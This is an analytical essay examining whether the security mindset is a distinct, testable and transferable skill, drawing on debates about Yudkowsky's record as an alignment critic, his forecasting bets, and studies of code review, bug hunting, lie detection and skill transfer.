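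The post begins with how people give credit in hindsight. If a critic lists 40 ways a company might be attacked and three of them happen, people remember only those three. Someone who says the company will mostly be fine gets no credit for being right, because nobody notices when a ransomware attack doesn't happen. Security researchers also earn more when the dangers look larger. The post doesn't accuse alignment researchers of exaggerating for money, and its author found the ones they had met extraordinarily sincere.

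Inexperienced attackers are also bad at imagining defenders. They can easily describe an attack that convinces an ordinary, careful engineer but only almost works, because the people who built the system had thought of it. Chess players call this "seeing ghosts". A player who can't analyse a complicated position imagines threats that aren't there and loses by defending against them.

The post illustrates this with an invented conversation about fingerd, a 1980s network program written in C. The program's developer is talking to a security researcher who once heard someone at a party describe stack overflows, a kind of memory error. The researcher warns that C makes it easy to overwrite memory by accident, and that an attacker might use this to take control. When the developer asks how, the researcher guesses that the attacker would overwrite the program's own code. The developer makes that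 code read-only, and years later an attack succeeds by another route.

In the second version, the developer demands a proof of concept. The partygoer spends eight weeks on it and finds that the original guess was wrong. The real attack works on a program that sets aside 64 bytes for a password but doesn't check the password's length. In the partygoer's example, the computer uses a four-byte address, stored 800 bytes past the end of that space, to find where to continue after it finishes with the password. An attacker sends 64 + 800 + 4 = 868 bytes. The last four replace the address with one that points to instructions in the attacker's own message that hand over control. The developer now knows to stop the computer from running anything stored in that part of memory.

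Even this doesn't make fingerd secure, because in the story an attacker later finds a way to reuse code already in the program. According to the post, the demonstration still helped, because both people now understood the real attack and could reason from it about what might come next.

The story supports vague warnings more than its author may have intended. The partygoer was right from the start that C was dangerous. The author says the proper solution was to change the language or the compiler, the program that translates code for the machine, so that this kind of mistake became impossible. That solution follows from the general warning, whereas the demonstration led to a narrower fix, which failed. A strict rule of ignoring undemonstrated flaws would have kept the developer from chasing imaginary ones, but he would also have ignored a true warning until somebody spent eight weeks demonstrating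 the flaw.

A reader of the post raised the more obvious difficulty that nobody should build a misaligned superintelligence as a proof of concept (POC). The reader still thought alignment research had improved as people did more experiments and demonstrations, and suggested a softer rule, "POC || admit you're unsure", where "||" means "or".

This compromise suits a tacit skill. A critic with a strong hunch can say that a plan has a 70% chance of failing, that they can't demonstrate it, and where they would look first. Others can then investigate, and can record whether the critic was right if the plan is ever tried. Under this compromise, a hunch alone would rarely justify near certainty.

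Researchers can also demonstrate a flaw in a small model, as DaemonicSigil did with optimization demons. The dispute is then about whether a larger model would have the same flaw. This is still progress, because people can test that question, as Mini did.

### Yudkowsky's own test

Yudkowsky accepts that critics should prove their competence. He said on the podcast that any fool can build a code they think will work, and that we find out who the real experts are by seeing who can break existing codes. *Show me what you've broken*, a page on the website Arbital, where he published much of his writing about alignment, applies Schneier's rule to the field. To demonstrate competence, people should first expose "technically demonstrable flaws in existing solutions" and try to solve the whole problem later.

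This answers two of the complaints well, since it identifies skilled people by something other than their agreement with Yudkowsky and gives Critic A no credit for saying no. But it counts only successes. Someone who has broken five proposals might also have wrongly dismissed fifty. Such mistakes are harder to catch in alignment than in computer security, where people can usually tell that a claim is false because the attack doesn't work. A mistaken objection to an alignment proposal can circulate for years.

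Hay's criticism of AIXI passes the test, since anyone who knows AIXI's definition can follow it. The criticism of Schmidhuber's compression goal passes under one precise reading of that goal. Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard's smile-based scheme doesn't clearly pass, because it depends on disputed beliefs about training. These three examples are little evidence for a claim of rare ability, and Hay, not Yudkowsky, found the clearest flaw among them.

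A commenter on the Arbital page disputed the test even for cryptography. The commenter thought it might apply to cipher design, where "we couldn't break it" is generally the best result anyone can hope for. In most other parts of cryptography, people can say much more. For example, they can often prove that anyone who broke a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts have long failed to solve efficiently. You can check such a proof without knowing what its author has broken. Another participant replied that breaking a widely used system still brings great prestige in computer security.

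Both can be right. A record of breaking things shows that someone is good at attacking, and we depend on that record most when a design has no proof. Most alignment proposals don't have one. The commenter found the test debatable for them too, but didn't say what would replace it.

### The forecasting record

Because there are so few agreed breaks, people have looked at Yudkowsky's predictions instead. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which researcher Ben Garfinkel published in June 2022 after Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post, collects several that Garfinkel thought had gone badly. Two of these gave dates that passed without the predictions coming true. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky argued in 1999, when he was about 20, that molecule-sized machines would probably arrive by 2010 and lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team's AI to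 surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Garfinkel also criticised Yudkowsky's side of a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky pictured a small team using a few deep insights and little computing power to build a program that would rewrite itself and rapidly transform the world. Progress since then has taken enormous amounts of computing power and data, which is closer to what Hanson expected. Hanson also made mistakes, such as praising Cyc, an AI project that Garfinkel now considers a clear dead end.

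Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. He later explained that he had used the first examples that came to mind, and that he might drop one about a mathematical argument for AI risk. He stood by his conclusion that Yudkowsky tends towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. The examples give some reason to suspect this, but we can't calculate a success rate from them because we don't know whether they were drawn from ten predictions or several hundred.

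One reader objected that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for people who explore new subjects, and that more cautious people look better partly because they never say anything bold. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but thought that whether his probabilities deserved extra weight was a separate question. The same distinction applies to critics who use the security mindset. A critic who produces ten original objections, five of them wrong, is very useful if other people can examine all ten. But if the critic can only report that a plan feels doomed, other people can't tell whether that feeling is right, so they need to know how often the critic's feelings have been right before.

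Pope's example of generative adversarial networks, or GANs, is closer to this kind of judgment. A GAN trains one network to make images that a second network misclassifies as real. Yudkowsky argued that Christiano's complicated plans wouldn't work on the first try, and wrote that in a world where they did, GANs would have worked on the first try too. He evidently assumed that GANs hadn't, but their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, has said that they did, in less than 24 hours.

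Yudkowsky's sense of difficulty led him to believe that GANs, a method that works, must have failed at first. This is only one case, but it is a rare chance to check that sense for a false alarm. A reader who counted the case against Yudkowsky added that GANs are still finicky, and had heard rumours that many others had tried similar ideas and failed. Pope also argued that machine learning offers far more examples to learn from than alignment does, so anyone's sense of difficulty should be more accurate in machine learning.

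Yudkowsky's old remarks about neural networks are harder to judge right or wrong. In 2008 he mocked people who expected a network to become intelligent because it was parallel and complicated like a brain: "And nothing happens. Why should it?" Pope read this as a dismissal of the approach that later succeeded. Yudkowsky's defenders read it as a criticism of a bad analogy, and it was that too. One of them pointed out that he had separately objected to not knowing how your AI works.

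In the same period Yudkowsky wrote that you need a concept of lift to build a flying machine, and that it is hard to build one if all you know is that birds somehow fly. One reader replied that the Montgolfier brothers saw that cloth floats over a fire and got a balloon into the air by trial and error. Deep learning has succeeded in much the same way. That counts against what Yudkowsky seems to have expected, but he never gave a date or a probability, so each side can still interpret the result in its own favor.

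A prediction that seems to have come true may also have been too vague to be shown wrong. MIRI's first blog post, in 2007, suggested that an AI could earn money, be charismatic and do interesting things over the Internet without a robot body. Few people took such ideas seriously then, and they have held up well. But one reader later pointed out that if AI had lacked charisma in 2025, that wouldn't have shown that AI can't be charismatic. MIRI deserves credit for taking powerful AI seriously early on, though it is hard to say how much.

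Yudkowsky's clearest success is a bet with Christiano. In late 2021 they discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records Christiano's estimate as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano conceded.

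Yudkowsky earned one "bit" of credit under the terms Christiano set out, because he had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. In principle, someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. If no AI had won, Christiano would have gained a factor of only about 1.1 (0.92/0.84). Christiano thought it would be reasonable to change one's mind less than this, since neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

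There are other reasons not to give it too much weight. One reader believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%, in which case Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's but not better than most of the field's. The medal also depended partly on luck. As Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains, the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved.

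More importantly, the bet was about what AI could do, and someone could predict that very well but be poor at judging whether an alignment proposal would work. Forecasters can check predictions about capabilities against test scores. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* argued that nobody can grade whether a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong, so for now "aligned" is "a claim, not a measurement". This is a little too strong, since researchers can measure particular kinds of misbehaviour, but there is no agreed score for alignment as a whole.

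Christiano and Yudkowsky had also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make surprising predictions. Yudkowsky had named a few that he thought fitted Christiano's view of the future better than his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, or someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model. But they couldn't find a clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

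## Do some people reliably find flaws that others miss?

Nobody can yet grade most judgments about alignment, but skill at finding flaws is easier to test in computer security. A claimed attack usually either works or doesn't, so researchers can count the real flaws and false alarms each person reports. If a few people have a rare talent for finding flaws, those counts should show it.

### One habit or several?

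It isn't clear that the security mindset is a single ability. Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023) noted in *The security mindset* that it has no common definition, although some employers want to hire people who have it and some teachers are trying to cultivate it. They wrote a minimal description based on the existing literature and interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified with the mindset.

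From what these people said, the researchers concluded that the mindset has three connected parts: monitoring (watching for anything odd), investigating (checking whether an oddity points to a security flaw) and evaluating (judging how much the flaw matters in its wider context). The student who collected her car from the Toyota service centre did all three. She noticed that the attendant had asked only for a surname, worked out how a thief could use that, and decided that the dealer didn't need to change anything.

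Schoenmakers and colleagues also found that the parts develop in different ways, so someone might be strong in one and weak in another. Someone who monitors constantly but evaluates badly will raise many alarms about things that don't matter. Someone who evaluates well but rarely notices anything odd could still be good at judging flaws that others point out.

The professionals mostly spoke well of their mindset, but some mentioned strain on their mental health, tension at work and harm to their personal relationships. People who only wanted to flatter themselves might have left those out, though people can also complain about a talent to suggest that they have it.

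Arne Padmos had already argued in a 2018 paper, *Against Mindset*, that there was little evidence for a single security attitude, and had proposed several in its place. The interviews fit that view reasonably well, but they can't establish it. In them, people who believe they have the mindset describe their own thinking, which is a good source of ideas to test. Nobody tested whether these people find more flaws than their colleagues, so Amber's question to Coral, about how she knows that she has the skill, applies to all 21 of them. The researchers also didn't interview a comparison group, so they can't show that other people think differently.

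In 2018, Votipka and colleagues interviewed hackers and professional software testers about how they look for vulnerabilities. Both groups described much the same process. The researchers attributed the difference in their results largely to experience, which had given the groups different knowledge of the systems they worked on. These are self-reports, but they suggest that the difference comes from knowledge rather than a special way of thinking.

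### Giving everyone the same code

A more direct test is to have many people examine the same program. In one experiment, researchers hired 30 web developers to read the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. These were of three common types, which let attackers run code in other visitors' browsers, make a visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended, or send their own commands to the application's database.

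None of the developers found all seven vulnerabilities. That shows the task was hard, but it says little about whether some of them were better than others. If all 30 were equally good, and each had a one in three chance of spotting any particular flaw, the chance that a given developer would find all seven would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^7 \approx \tfrac{1}{2{,}200}.$$

Luck would also make these identical developers look unequal. On average, one or two of the 30 would find at least five flaws, and one or two would find none. An employer who saw only those scores might conclude that the developers differed greatly in skill.

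More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate or effective. This is weak evidence that experience doesn't matter, because with 30 people a correlation has to be above about 0.36 to be statistically significant, and a modest but useful effect could easily fall below that. The result also doesn't particularly support the idea that finding flaws is a talent, because even if experience makes no difference, the remaining differences between developers could come from talent, effort on the day, or luck.

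The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Suppose a program has 70 suspicious places, seven of which are real flaws. A reviewer who reports ten of them at random will find one real flaw on average, and a reviewer who reports 40 at random will find four. If we counted only real flaws, the second reviewer would seem four times as good, although both are guessing. A reviewer who reports only ten places and is right about four of them, however, can tell flaws from sound code.

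The correlation doesn't prove that the developers were guessing, since those who worked longest may have found more of everything. But it shows why a list of someone's successes can't measure their skill on its own, even in a field where people can check every success.

### What does telling people to look achieve?

If the security mindset is a habit of asking how things could fail, prompting people who lack it to ask that question should help them. Researchers tried something like this with 146 people, mostly software developers. The participants reviewed code that failed to check its input properly, a mistake that can let a customer order a negative number of items. The researchers then prompted them and had them review the code again.

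The prompt had an effect, so some participants had probably missed the flaw because they weren't looking for it, though a second look may also have helped. Many still couldn't find it, but people detected the flaw far more easily when the code made a well-known kind of attack visible. How often participants reviewed code, and whether they thought about security when writing it, also affected whether they found the flaw.

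So some people don't ask the question, and others ask it but can't answer it. Knowing the standard attacks seems to help with the answer, and people can learn those from a book. Coral would reply that finding a flaw that doesn't match any familiar attack is what she means by deep security. The experiment doesn't show whether the participants who found such a flaw had a lasting ability. Testing that would require giving them several unfamiliar flaws and seeing whether the same people kept succeeding.

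Evidence from real code reviews is less favourable to experience. Researchers built a statistical model to distinguish reviews that had caught a vulnerability from reviews that had missed one. Given one of each, the model would correctly identify the miss 91% of the time. Reviewers with more experience of reviewing were more likely to miss a vulnerability, as were those reviewing changes that touched more files and directories.

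Teams may give their most experienced reviewers the hardest changes, or so many changes that they have to hurry, so the result doesn't show that reviewing code makes people worse at it. But it is a reason to be wary of picking reviewers by seniority, and it shows how much a reviewer's success can depend on the work they are assigned.

### Builders against breakers

Contests give people more time and a reason to try. Parker, Hicks and colleagues ran three contests with 156 teams in 2015 and 2016, and analysed them in *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2019). Most participants had just finished a series of online security courses, and they had about ten years of programming experience on average. The rest were university students.

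Each team had about two weeks to write a program to a published specification and then about two weeks to attack the other teams' programs, with full access to their code. In the first contest, teams had to build a tamper-proof log for an art gallery's security system. In the second, they had to build a bank and a cash machine that could communicate safely even when an attacker controlled the connection. In the third, they had to build a database that several users could share without reading one another's private data.

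Teams had to prove every flaw they reported by submitting a test that exposed it, as under the proof-of-concept rule. For an ordinary bug, the organisers' software ran the test on a reference program and on the target, and accepted the report only if the reference program passed and the target failed.

The software accepted 14,010 of the 32,246 reports, or 43%, even though teams could try out their tests before submitting them and the rules limited how many they could submit against each program. Some of the rejected reports were probably badly written tests for real bugs. Still, these were trained people with the code in front of them, and a critic who never has to submit a test would have no way of learning which objections would be rejected.

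In these contests, skill at building programs was associated with skill at breaking them, although Schneier contrasted thinking about how to make things work with thinking about how to make them fail. Of the 141 teams that attacked other programs, those that had also built a qualifying program found about four more security bugs than those that hadn't, after allowing for team size and the particular contest. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 7.9, so the real difference could be very small.

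The bar for qualifying was also low. A program qualified if it ran, passed the basic tests of correctness and wasn't deliberately hard to read. Of the 141 teams, 115 qualified, 18 tried and failed, and eight didn't try. The result therefore mostly compares teams that could finish a working program with teams that couldn't, and doesn't show that the best builders were the best breakers.

Parker and colleagues thought that building a system teaches people how similar systems might fail, and suggested that general programming ability may also help people break systems. Coral calls the security mindset a talent distinct from programming ability. That could still be true, because distinct abilities can be correlated, but the results of these contests can be explained without a separate talent.

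Larger teams also found more security bugs, about 1.2 more for each additional member. Having built a qualifying program was therefore associated with roughly the same increase as having three more team members. Teams with more programming experience had somewhat higher overall scores, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers' best model of security bugs didn't include experience.

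About a quarter of the teams used advanced techniques such as fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of strange inputs, but these gave no meaningful advantage. Parker and colleagues explained that such techniques are good at finding crashes, whereas most of the security flaws here came from poor design or misused cryptography. This slightly supports the importance of human insight, because finding those flaws required somebody to understand what the program was supposed to protect.

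The biggest difference was between contests. Teams attacking the database found nearly ten more security bugs than teams attacking the gallery log. The database contest let teams report up to five security bugs per program instead of two, and an attack that worked on one database was easier to try on the others. Since one idea could count many times across the 29 databases, a team's total was a poor measure of how many ideas it had.

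Team size, building and the choice of contest together explain about 20% of the variation in how many security bugs teams found. Talent may well explain some of the other 80%, but hours of work, knowledge that the researchers didn't measure, and luck must also explain some of it. The analysis can't separate these factors because it doesn't follow the same people from one contest to the next.

### Why would a few people find most of the flaws?

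The same problem arises with bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws in their software. A small share of participants typically submits a large share of the reports, but the list of top earners may not be a ranking of talent.

But differences in time alone could produce a list like that. Suppose 1,000 people are equally good at finding bugs, and each finds one per 100 hours on average. If 900 of them spend ten hours each, they will find about 90 bugs. If the other 100 spend 500 hours each, they will find about 500. A tenth of the people would then have found about 85% of the bugs without being any better at finding them.

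Luck would also make results vary within the committed group. Each of the 100 members should find five bugs on average, but about three would find ten or more, and about four would find one or none. The lucky ones might then get invitations to private programmes with fewer competitors, which would help them stay ahead.

Knowledge builds up in a similar way. Someone who has learned how one payment system mishandles refunds can check 50 other shops for the same mistake in an afternoon. Other people could acquire this seemingly uncanny eye for flaws by doing the same work.

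The right kind of repeated measurement can tell these explanations apart. If the differences are only luck, the people at the top of one contest will be no more likely than anyone else to reach the top of the next. Stable talent should keep them near the top, but so should time and knowledge, because someone who worked 500 hours last year will probably do so again and will still know what they learned.

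To separate talent from time invested, an organiser would have to give everyone the same number of hours on a kind of software unfamiliar to all of them. Any advantage from long hours or from knowing one kind of system should then mostly disappear, leaving the talent for seeing flaws. The separation would be imperfect, because veterans have general knowledge that beginners lack, and talented people may have put in more hours because they enjoyed succeeding. Testing beginners and then following them through the same amount of practice would help, though it also raises the question of what training can do.

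A simple model shows how much of a lead to expect on a second test. Treat a person's score as the sum of a stable part, with variance $\sigma_T^2$, and a chance part, with variance $\sigma_E^2$. The reliability of the test is the stable share of the total variance:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}.$$

If the average score is $\mu$ and someone scores $x$ on the first test, the best simple prediction for the second is

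$$\mu + \rho\,(x - \mu).$$

If people find five bugs on average in a test with a reliability of 0.3, someone who found 25 should find about 11 next time. They are probably well above average, but less than half as good as their first score suggested. Averaging five such tests raises the reliability to about 0.68, and averaging ten raises it to about 0.81. A single spectacular find is closer to one test than to ten, so it is weaker evidence of skill than a record of many tests.

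### The wizards of lie detection

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about lie detection. Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman claimed to have discovered "wizards", rare people who are extraordinarily good at telling when someone is lying. In 2007 Bond and Uysal argued that chance could explain the results, and O'Sullivan defended the claim in the same journal.

In an earlier test by Ekman, according to Science News' *Deception Detection*, about 500 Secret Service agents, polygraph examiners and judges watched ten one-minute videos of nurses describing the pleasant nature films they said they were watching. Half of the nurses were actually watching gruesome medical films. The viewers had to say which nurses were telling the truth.

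If 500 people took a test like this and guessed every answer, about 27 would get at least eight out of ten, and about five would get at least nine. Anyone who looked only at the top scorers would see accuracy of 80% or better. If those 27 guessed again on a second test, only one or two would get at least eight again.

The group can also be better than chance without containing any wizards. If all 500 were equally able and right 60% of the time, about 84 of them would score eight or more out of ten. On a second test those 84 would average six, like everyone else. So evidence that a profession beats guessing doesn't show that some of its members are better than the rest.

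Retesting the top scorers helps rule out luck, but how well it does so depends on the rules. If 10,000 people guess on a ten-question test, with a 50% chance of getting each question right, about 107 will score at least nine. Suppose those 107 take two more such tests, where passing means scoring at least eight. If they must pass both, the chance that even one guesser gets through is only about one in four. If passing either is enough, about 11 will get through, having done well on at least two of their three tests. A report that described only those 11 people and their scores would look impressive.

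This argument shows that top scores alone are weak evidence, but wizards could still exist, and other researchers have looked for them. In *Deception Detection Expertise*, Gary Bond (2008; not the Bond of Bond and Uysal) showed students and law enforcement staff videotaped statements by paroled felons. He planned to assess any experts twice, using four tests, and identified two, both correctional officers who were more than 80% accurate in the first assessment. Two people who have been through repeated testing are better evidence than 20 who did well once, though two is a very small number on which to base an account of expertise.

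Psychologist Aldert Vrij got a different result with police officers. They did better than participants in laboratory studies usually do, but Vrij told Science News that, in early findings, none was consistently good or bad. "Nobody is 80 percent overall," he said. We would expect roughly this result if the officers had similar abilities and their scores differed mostly by luck.

Whether people differ consistently in detecting lies also depends on the kind of lie. *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009) describes experiments in which university students judged video clips in two sessions a week apart. They had difficulty with every type of lie. Students who did better in one session also tended to do better in the other when the clips showed children answering yes-or-no questions about something they might have done wrong, but there was no significant correlation between the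 sessions when the clips showed adults giving true or invented accounts. Evidently, people can differ consistently on one task but not on a similar one, even when none of them is very good at either. A company that had found a consistent web tester would therefore still need to check whether that person was any good at examining cash machines.

Success is much better evidence of skill in computer security than in lie detection. A person can judge eight videos out of ten correctly by tossing a coin, but nobody writes a working attack by chance. Each successful attack is evidence that its author understood something, even if luck decided who looked in the right place first. Bond and Uysal's argument therefore casts less doubt on the skill of a hacker who publishes attacks than on that of a person who only answers "lie" or "truth".

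A critic who says that a plan is doomed but can't say why is in the same position as a lie detector. We can judge such a critic only by how often they are right, and that takes many verdicts. If half the cases are sound and half are flawed, a critic who is right 70% of the time would need to give about 37 verdicts to have an 80% chance of passing a test that a guesser passes one time in 20. But if 100 guessers take that test, about five will pass. With a test strict enough that there is only about a one in 20 chance of any of them passing, the critic would need to give about 100 verdicts, each on a case where somebody later finds out the right answer.

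## Does adversarial thinking carry over from one field to another?

No critic has 100 verdicts on alignment proposals that later events have confirmed or refuted. Trust in a critic therefore has to rest partly on skill they have shown elsewhere, such as in breaking ciphers or software, and that skill is useful only if it carries over to alignment. Schneier thought the security mindset carried over very widely. He wrote that it could benefit people in any career and would make them more sceptical citizens and more sophisticated consumers. He offered no evidence, but psychologists have been testing similar claims for more than a century.

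Psychologists call it transfer when skill or training in one area improves performance in another. A tester who has broken into a dozen banks' websites and then does well against an online shop shows near transfer, because the two kinds of site run similar software and fail in similar ways. If the same tester could also see why a plan for training AI would go wrong, that would be far transfer, because the two fields are very different.

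### What psychologists have found

In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles until they were much better at it. When the same people then judged larger areas and other shapes, much of the improvement disappeared. Thorndike concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements.

If he was right, whether security skill carries over to alignment depends on the task. Working out whether an AI agent could get past a monitor is a lot like working out whether an intruder could, but predicting what goals a training method will produce has much less in common with either.

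People can also fail to use something they know. In experiments published in the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays, when rays strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About one person in ten found this solution unaided. Other people first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads, and about three in ten solved the problem. When the experimenters said that the story might help, about three-quarters solved it.

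Many people, then, could use the story but didn't think of it by themselves. This matters a lot for Yudkowsky's test in *AGI Ruin*, which is whether someone could write the list unprompted. It matters less for judging a proposal, because a colleague's request to find the flaw already serves as the hint.

Later researchers often tested programmes that promised to improve people's thinking in general, such as chess lessons for schoolchildren or short-term memory exercises. In 2019 Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues combined many earlier reviews and found that people got better at tasks like the ones they had practised. Improvement on very different tasks was close to zero once the researchers allowed for placebo effects and unpublished negative results.

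Most of those programmes lasted weeks or months, so they don't show how 20 years of attacking software affects a person. But very long practice can also produce narrow skill. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, yet they lose most of that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. A master's ability to see at a glance that a position is lost seems to depend on having seen thousands of similar positions, and nobody has seen thousands of alignment proposals succeed or fail.

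Some scholars think transfer is more common than this. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, a chapter on education, reports that some researchers find transfer very hard to demonstrate and others find it everywhere. Psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) that a century of research had done little to settle the matter because researchers had been comparing unlike cases. They proposed nine dimensions on which a new task can differ from the old one, including subject, physical setting, time elapsed, and how much people must remember on their own about what to do. They thought estimating a single effect size for far transfer was misguided.

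That is a reasonable warning against applying the chess-lesson results directly to security experts. Someone who moves from attacking software to criticising alignment proposals changes subject but may still work in much the same way, by writing down a design's assumptions and looking for a case that breaks one. Researchers would have to measure how much this helps, and the general finding is only a reason to start out doubtful.

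### Penalty kicks in the laboratory

Economists have tested a skill closer to adversarial thinking by studying whether people who outguess opponents for a living can still do it in an unfamiliar experimental game.

A penalty kick is a good example of the skill. Suppose the kicker's chance of scoring depends on where the kicker aims and where the goalkeeper dives, as seen from the kicker's side:

| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
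|---|---|---|
| Kicker aims left | 50% | 90% |
| Kicker aims right | 90% | 70% |

If the kicker aims left with probability $p$, the chance of scoring is $0.9 - 0.4p$ when the goalkeeper dives left and $0.7 + 0.2p$ when the goalkeeper dives right. These are equal when $p = 1/3$, and the kicker then scores about 77% of the time whatever the goalkeeper does. A kicker who aimed left half the time would score only 70% of the time against a goalkeeper who noticed and always dived left. Game theorists call aiming left a third of the time the kicker's minimax strategy. The kicker also has to avoid any pattern in the order of the kicks, because a goalkeeper could learn it.

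In *Experientia docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) had professional footballers play a laboratory game with the same structure as a situation they face on the pitch. The professionals mixed their moves in very close to the ideal proportions, and their choices didn't depend on their earlier ones. College students did much worse. The researchers found the same difference in a second game that neither group had met before. They concluded that the professionals had transferred their skill from the pitch to the laboratory.

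Wooders (2010) reexamined the same data in *Does Experience Teach?* and found that the professionals' play departed from minimax in several ways. For example, a player who chose an action too often in the first half of the experiment tended to choose it too rarely in the second. A player who should choose left in a third of 150 rounds might choose it 33 times in the first 75 and 17 times in the last 75, which gives exactly the ideal total of 50. But an opponent who saw the first half could predict that he would choose left less than a third of the time in the second, whereas a player who really chose at random would still choose it about 25 times.

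Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley also ran their own experiments on American professional footballers, world-class poker players, professional bridge players and students. None of the four groups came close to minimax play. FORRT's *Experientia Docet*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as a failed replication of the original result. Levitt and his coauthors thought the most likely explanation was that the professionals couldn't carry their skill at randomising into an unfamiliar setting.

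I find the failed replication more convincing than the original because it covered more kinds of expert, and particularly given Wooders's criticism. Poker players have strong reasons to be unpredictable and years of practice at it. If they can't manage it in a simple laboratory game, we shouldn't assume that a related skill will carry over to a much more distant field. Still, these experiments measured how well people make themselves hard to predict, which a person judging an alignment proposal doesn't need to do.

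### The same people in different games

Working out what an opponent will do is more relevant. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2014), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, tested whether people who do this in one kind of game also do it in another. They used a common scale for how many steps ahead a player reasons. A Level 0 player chooses at random, a Level 1 player chooses the best reply to Level 0, a Level 2 player chooses the best reply to Level 1, and so on.

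In one of the games, you choose a number from 100 to 500 and your opponent chooses a number from 300 to 900. You earn most if your number is 0.7 times your opponent's, and your opponent earns most by choosing 1.3 times yours. A Level 1 player expects the opponent to choose at random. In your position, that means expecting 600 on average and choosing 0.7 × 600 = 420. A Level 2 player expects a Level 1 opponent, who would expect you to average 300 and choose 1.3 × 300 = 390, so you would choose 0.7 × 390 = 273. A Level 3 player expects a Level 2 opponent, who would expect you to choose 420 and so choose 1.3 × 420 = 546. You would then choose 0.7 × 546, or about 382.

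The researchers had 116 students at Ohio State University play six of these guessing games and four "undercutting" games, in which a player usually wins by choosing a number exactly one below the opponent's. They estimated each student's level from their choices, then measured how often a student showed the same level in different games.

| Games compared | Same level | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
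| Undercutting games with each other | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Guessing games with each other | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| Undercutting games with guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

Students' levels were fairly consistent across the undercutting games, but they didn't help predict the same students' levels in the guessing games. If Ann had a higher level than Bob in one family of games, she was slightly more likely to have a lower level than him in the other. Five short tests, including an IQ test and a memory test, also generally failed to predict who would reason more steps ahead.

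Georganas and colleagues mention a similar finding from a study of chess players by De Sousa and others. Chess is an adversarial game, and its ratings measure skill well, but stronger players weren't more likely to reason strategically in number-guessing games. But the study also found that people who didn't reason strategically in those games tended not to in a game about requesting money either.

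I don't think the Ohio State experiment rules out a general skill, though, because the guessing games were a poor measuring instrument. A student's level in one guessing game predicted very little about their level in the next. If a test doesn't agree with itself, it can't agree with another test. When two tests have reliabilities $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, the correlation we should expect between their scores is

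$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}.$$

Suppose the underlying skills have a strong correlation of 0.8, the undercutting games have a reliability of 0.6, and the guessing games have a reliability of only 0.05. The expected correlation between scores is then about 0.14. With 116 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.18 to be statistically significant, so the experiment would probably miss the connection.

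The levels aren't quite a measure of skill either, because a clever player who expects simple opponents should choose a low level. Most of the other students in these games were at Level 1, so Level 2 players would have earned the most, and players who reasoned further ahead would have earned less. An earlier study of guessing games gave longer instructions, checked that people understood how to work out a best reply, and found that more of them fitted the theory. Georganas and colleagues suggest that different games trigger different ways of thinking, so someone may be able to reason several steps ahead but not do it in a particular game.

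That would make it harder to pick out good critics with a short test, because a person's score might depend on whether the test happened to trigger the right way of thinking.

### Teaching people to cheat

Computer-security teachers have been more interested in teaching adversarial thinking than in testing how far it carries over to other fields. Gregory Conti and James Caroland gave students on a US government cyber warfare course short notice of an exam in which they would have to write down the first 100 digits of pi from memory. They told the students to cheat, and said that anyone caught would fail.

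None of the 20 students was caught. One hid the digits by writing them in Chinese. Another realised that the teachers weren't giving out an official exam paper, so he or she wrote out the answers in advance and handed in that sheet. A third memorised the first ten digits and made up the rest, guessing correctly that nobody would check all 100.

The last two had found an assumption in the exam and got around it, which is good practice in the habit Schneier describes. But 20 students who have permission to cheat, time to prepare and a reason to succeed will probably find a way to do it. The exam may have shown the students an ability they already had instead of teaching them a new one, since there was no comparison group and the teachers didn't test whether the students later found more flaws in software or anything else.

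Other courses have even less to measure. In Carleton College's *Practicing your security mindset*, students post observations about the world to a class channel, earning three points for one post before the midterm break and three for another after it. Simple and unspectacular ideas are welcome. That is sensible if the purpose is practice, but a full mark shows only that a student posted twice. Kohno's students in Washington wrote much more detailed reviews, but that course didn't test whether the habit lasted or carried over to other fields either.

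Seth Hamman and colleagues came closer to an experiment. They taught cybersecurity students some basic game theory and reported in 2017 that the students became better at anticipating what other people would do. But they measured this with strategic games, which resemble the material they had just taught. The Ohio State students' performance in one kind of game revealed little about their performance in another, so we can't assume that Hamman's students would also be better at finding flaws in a network.

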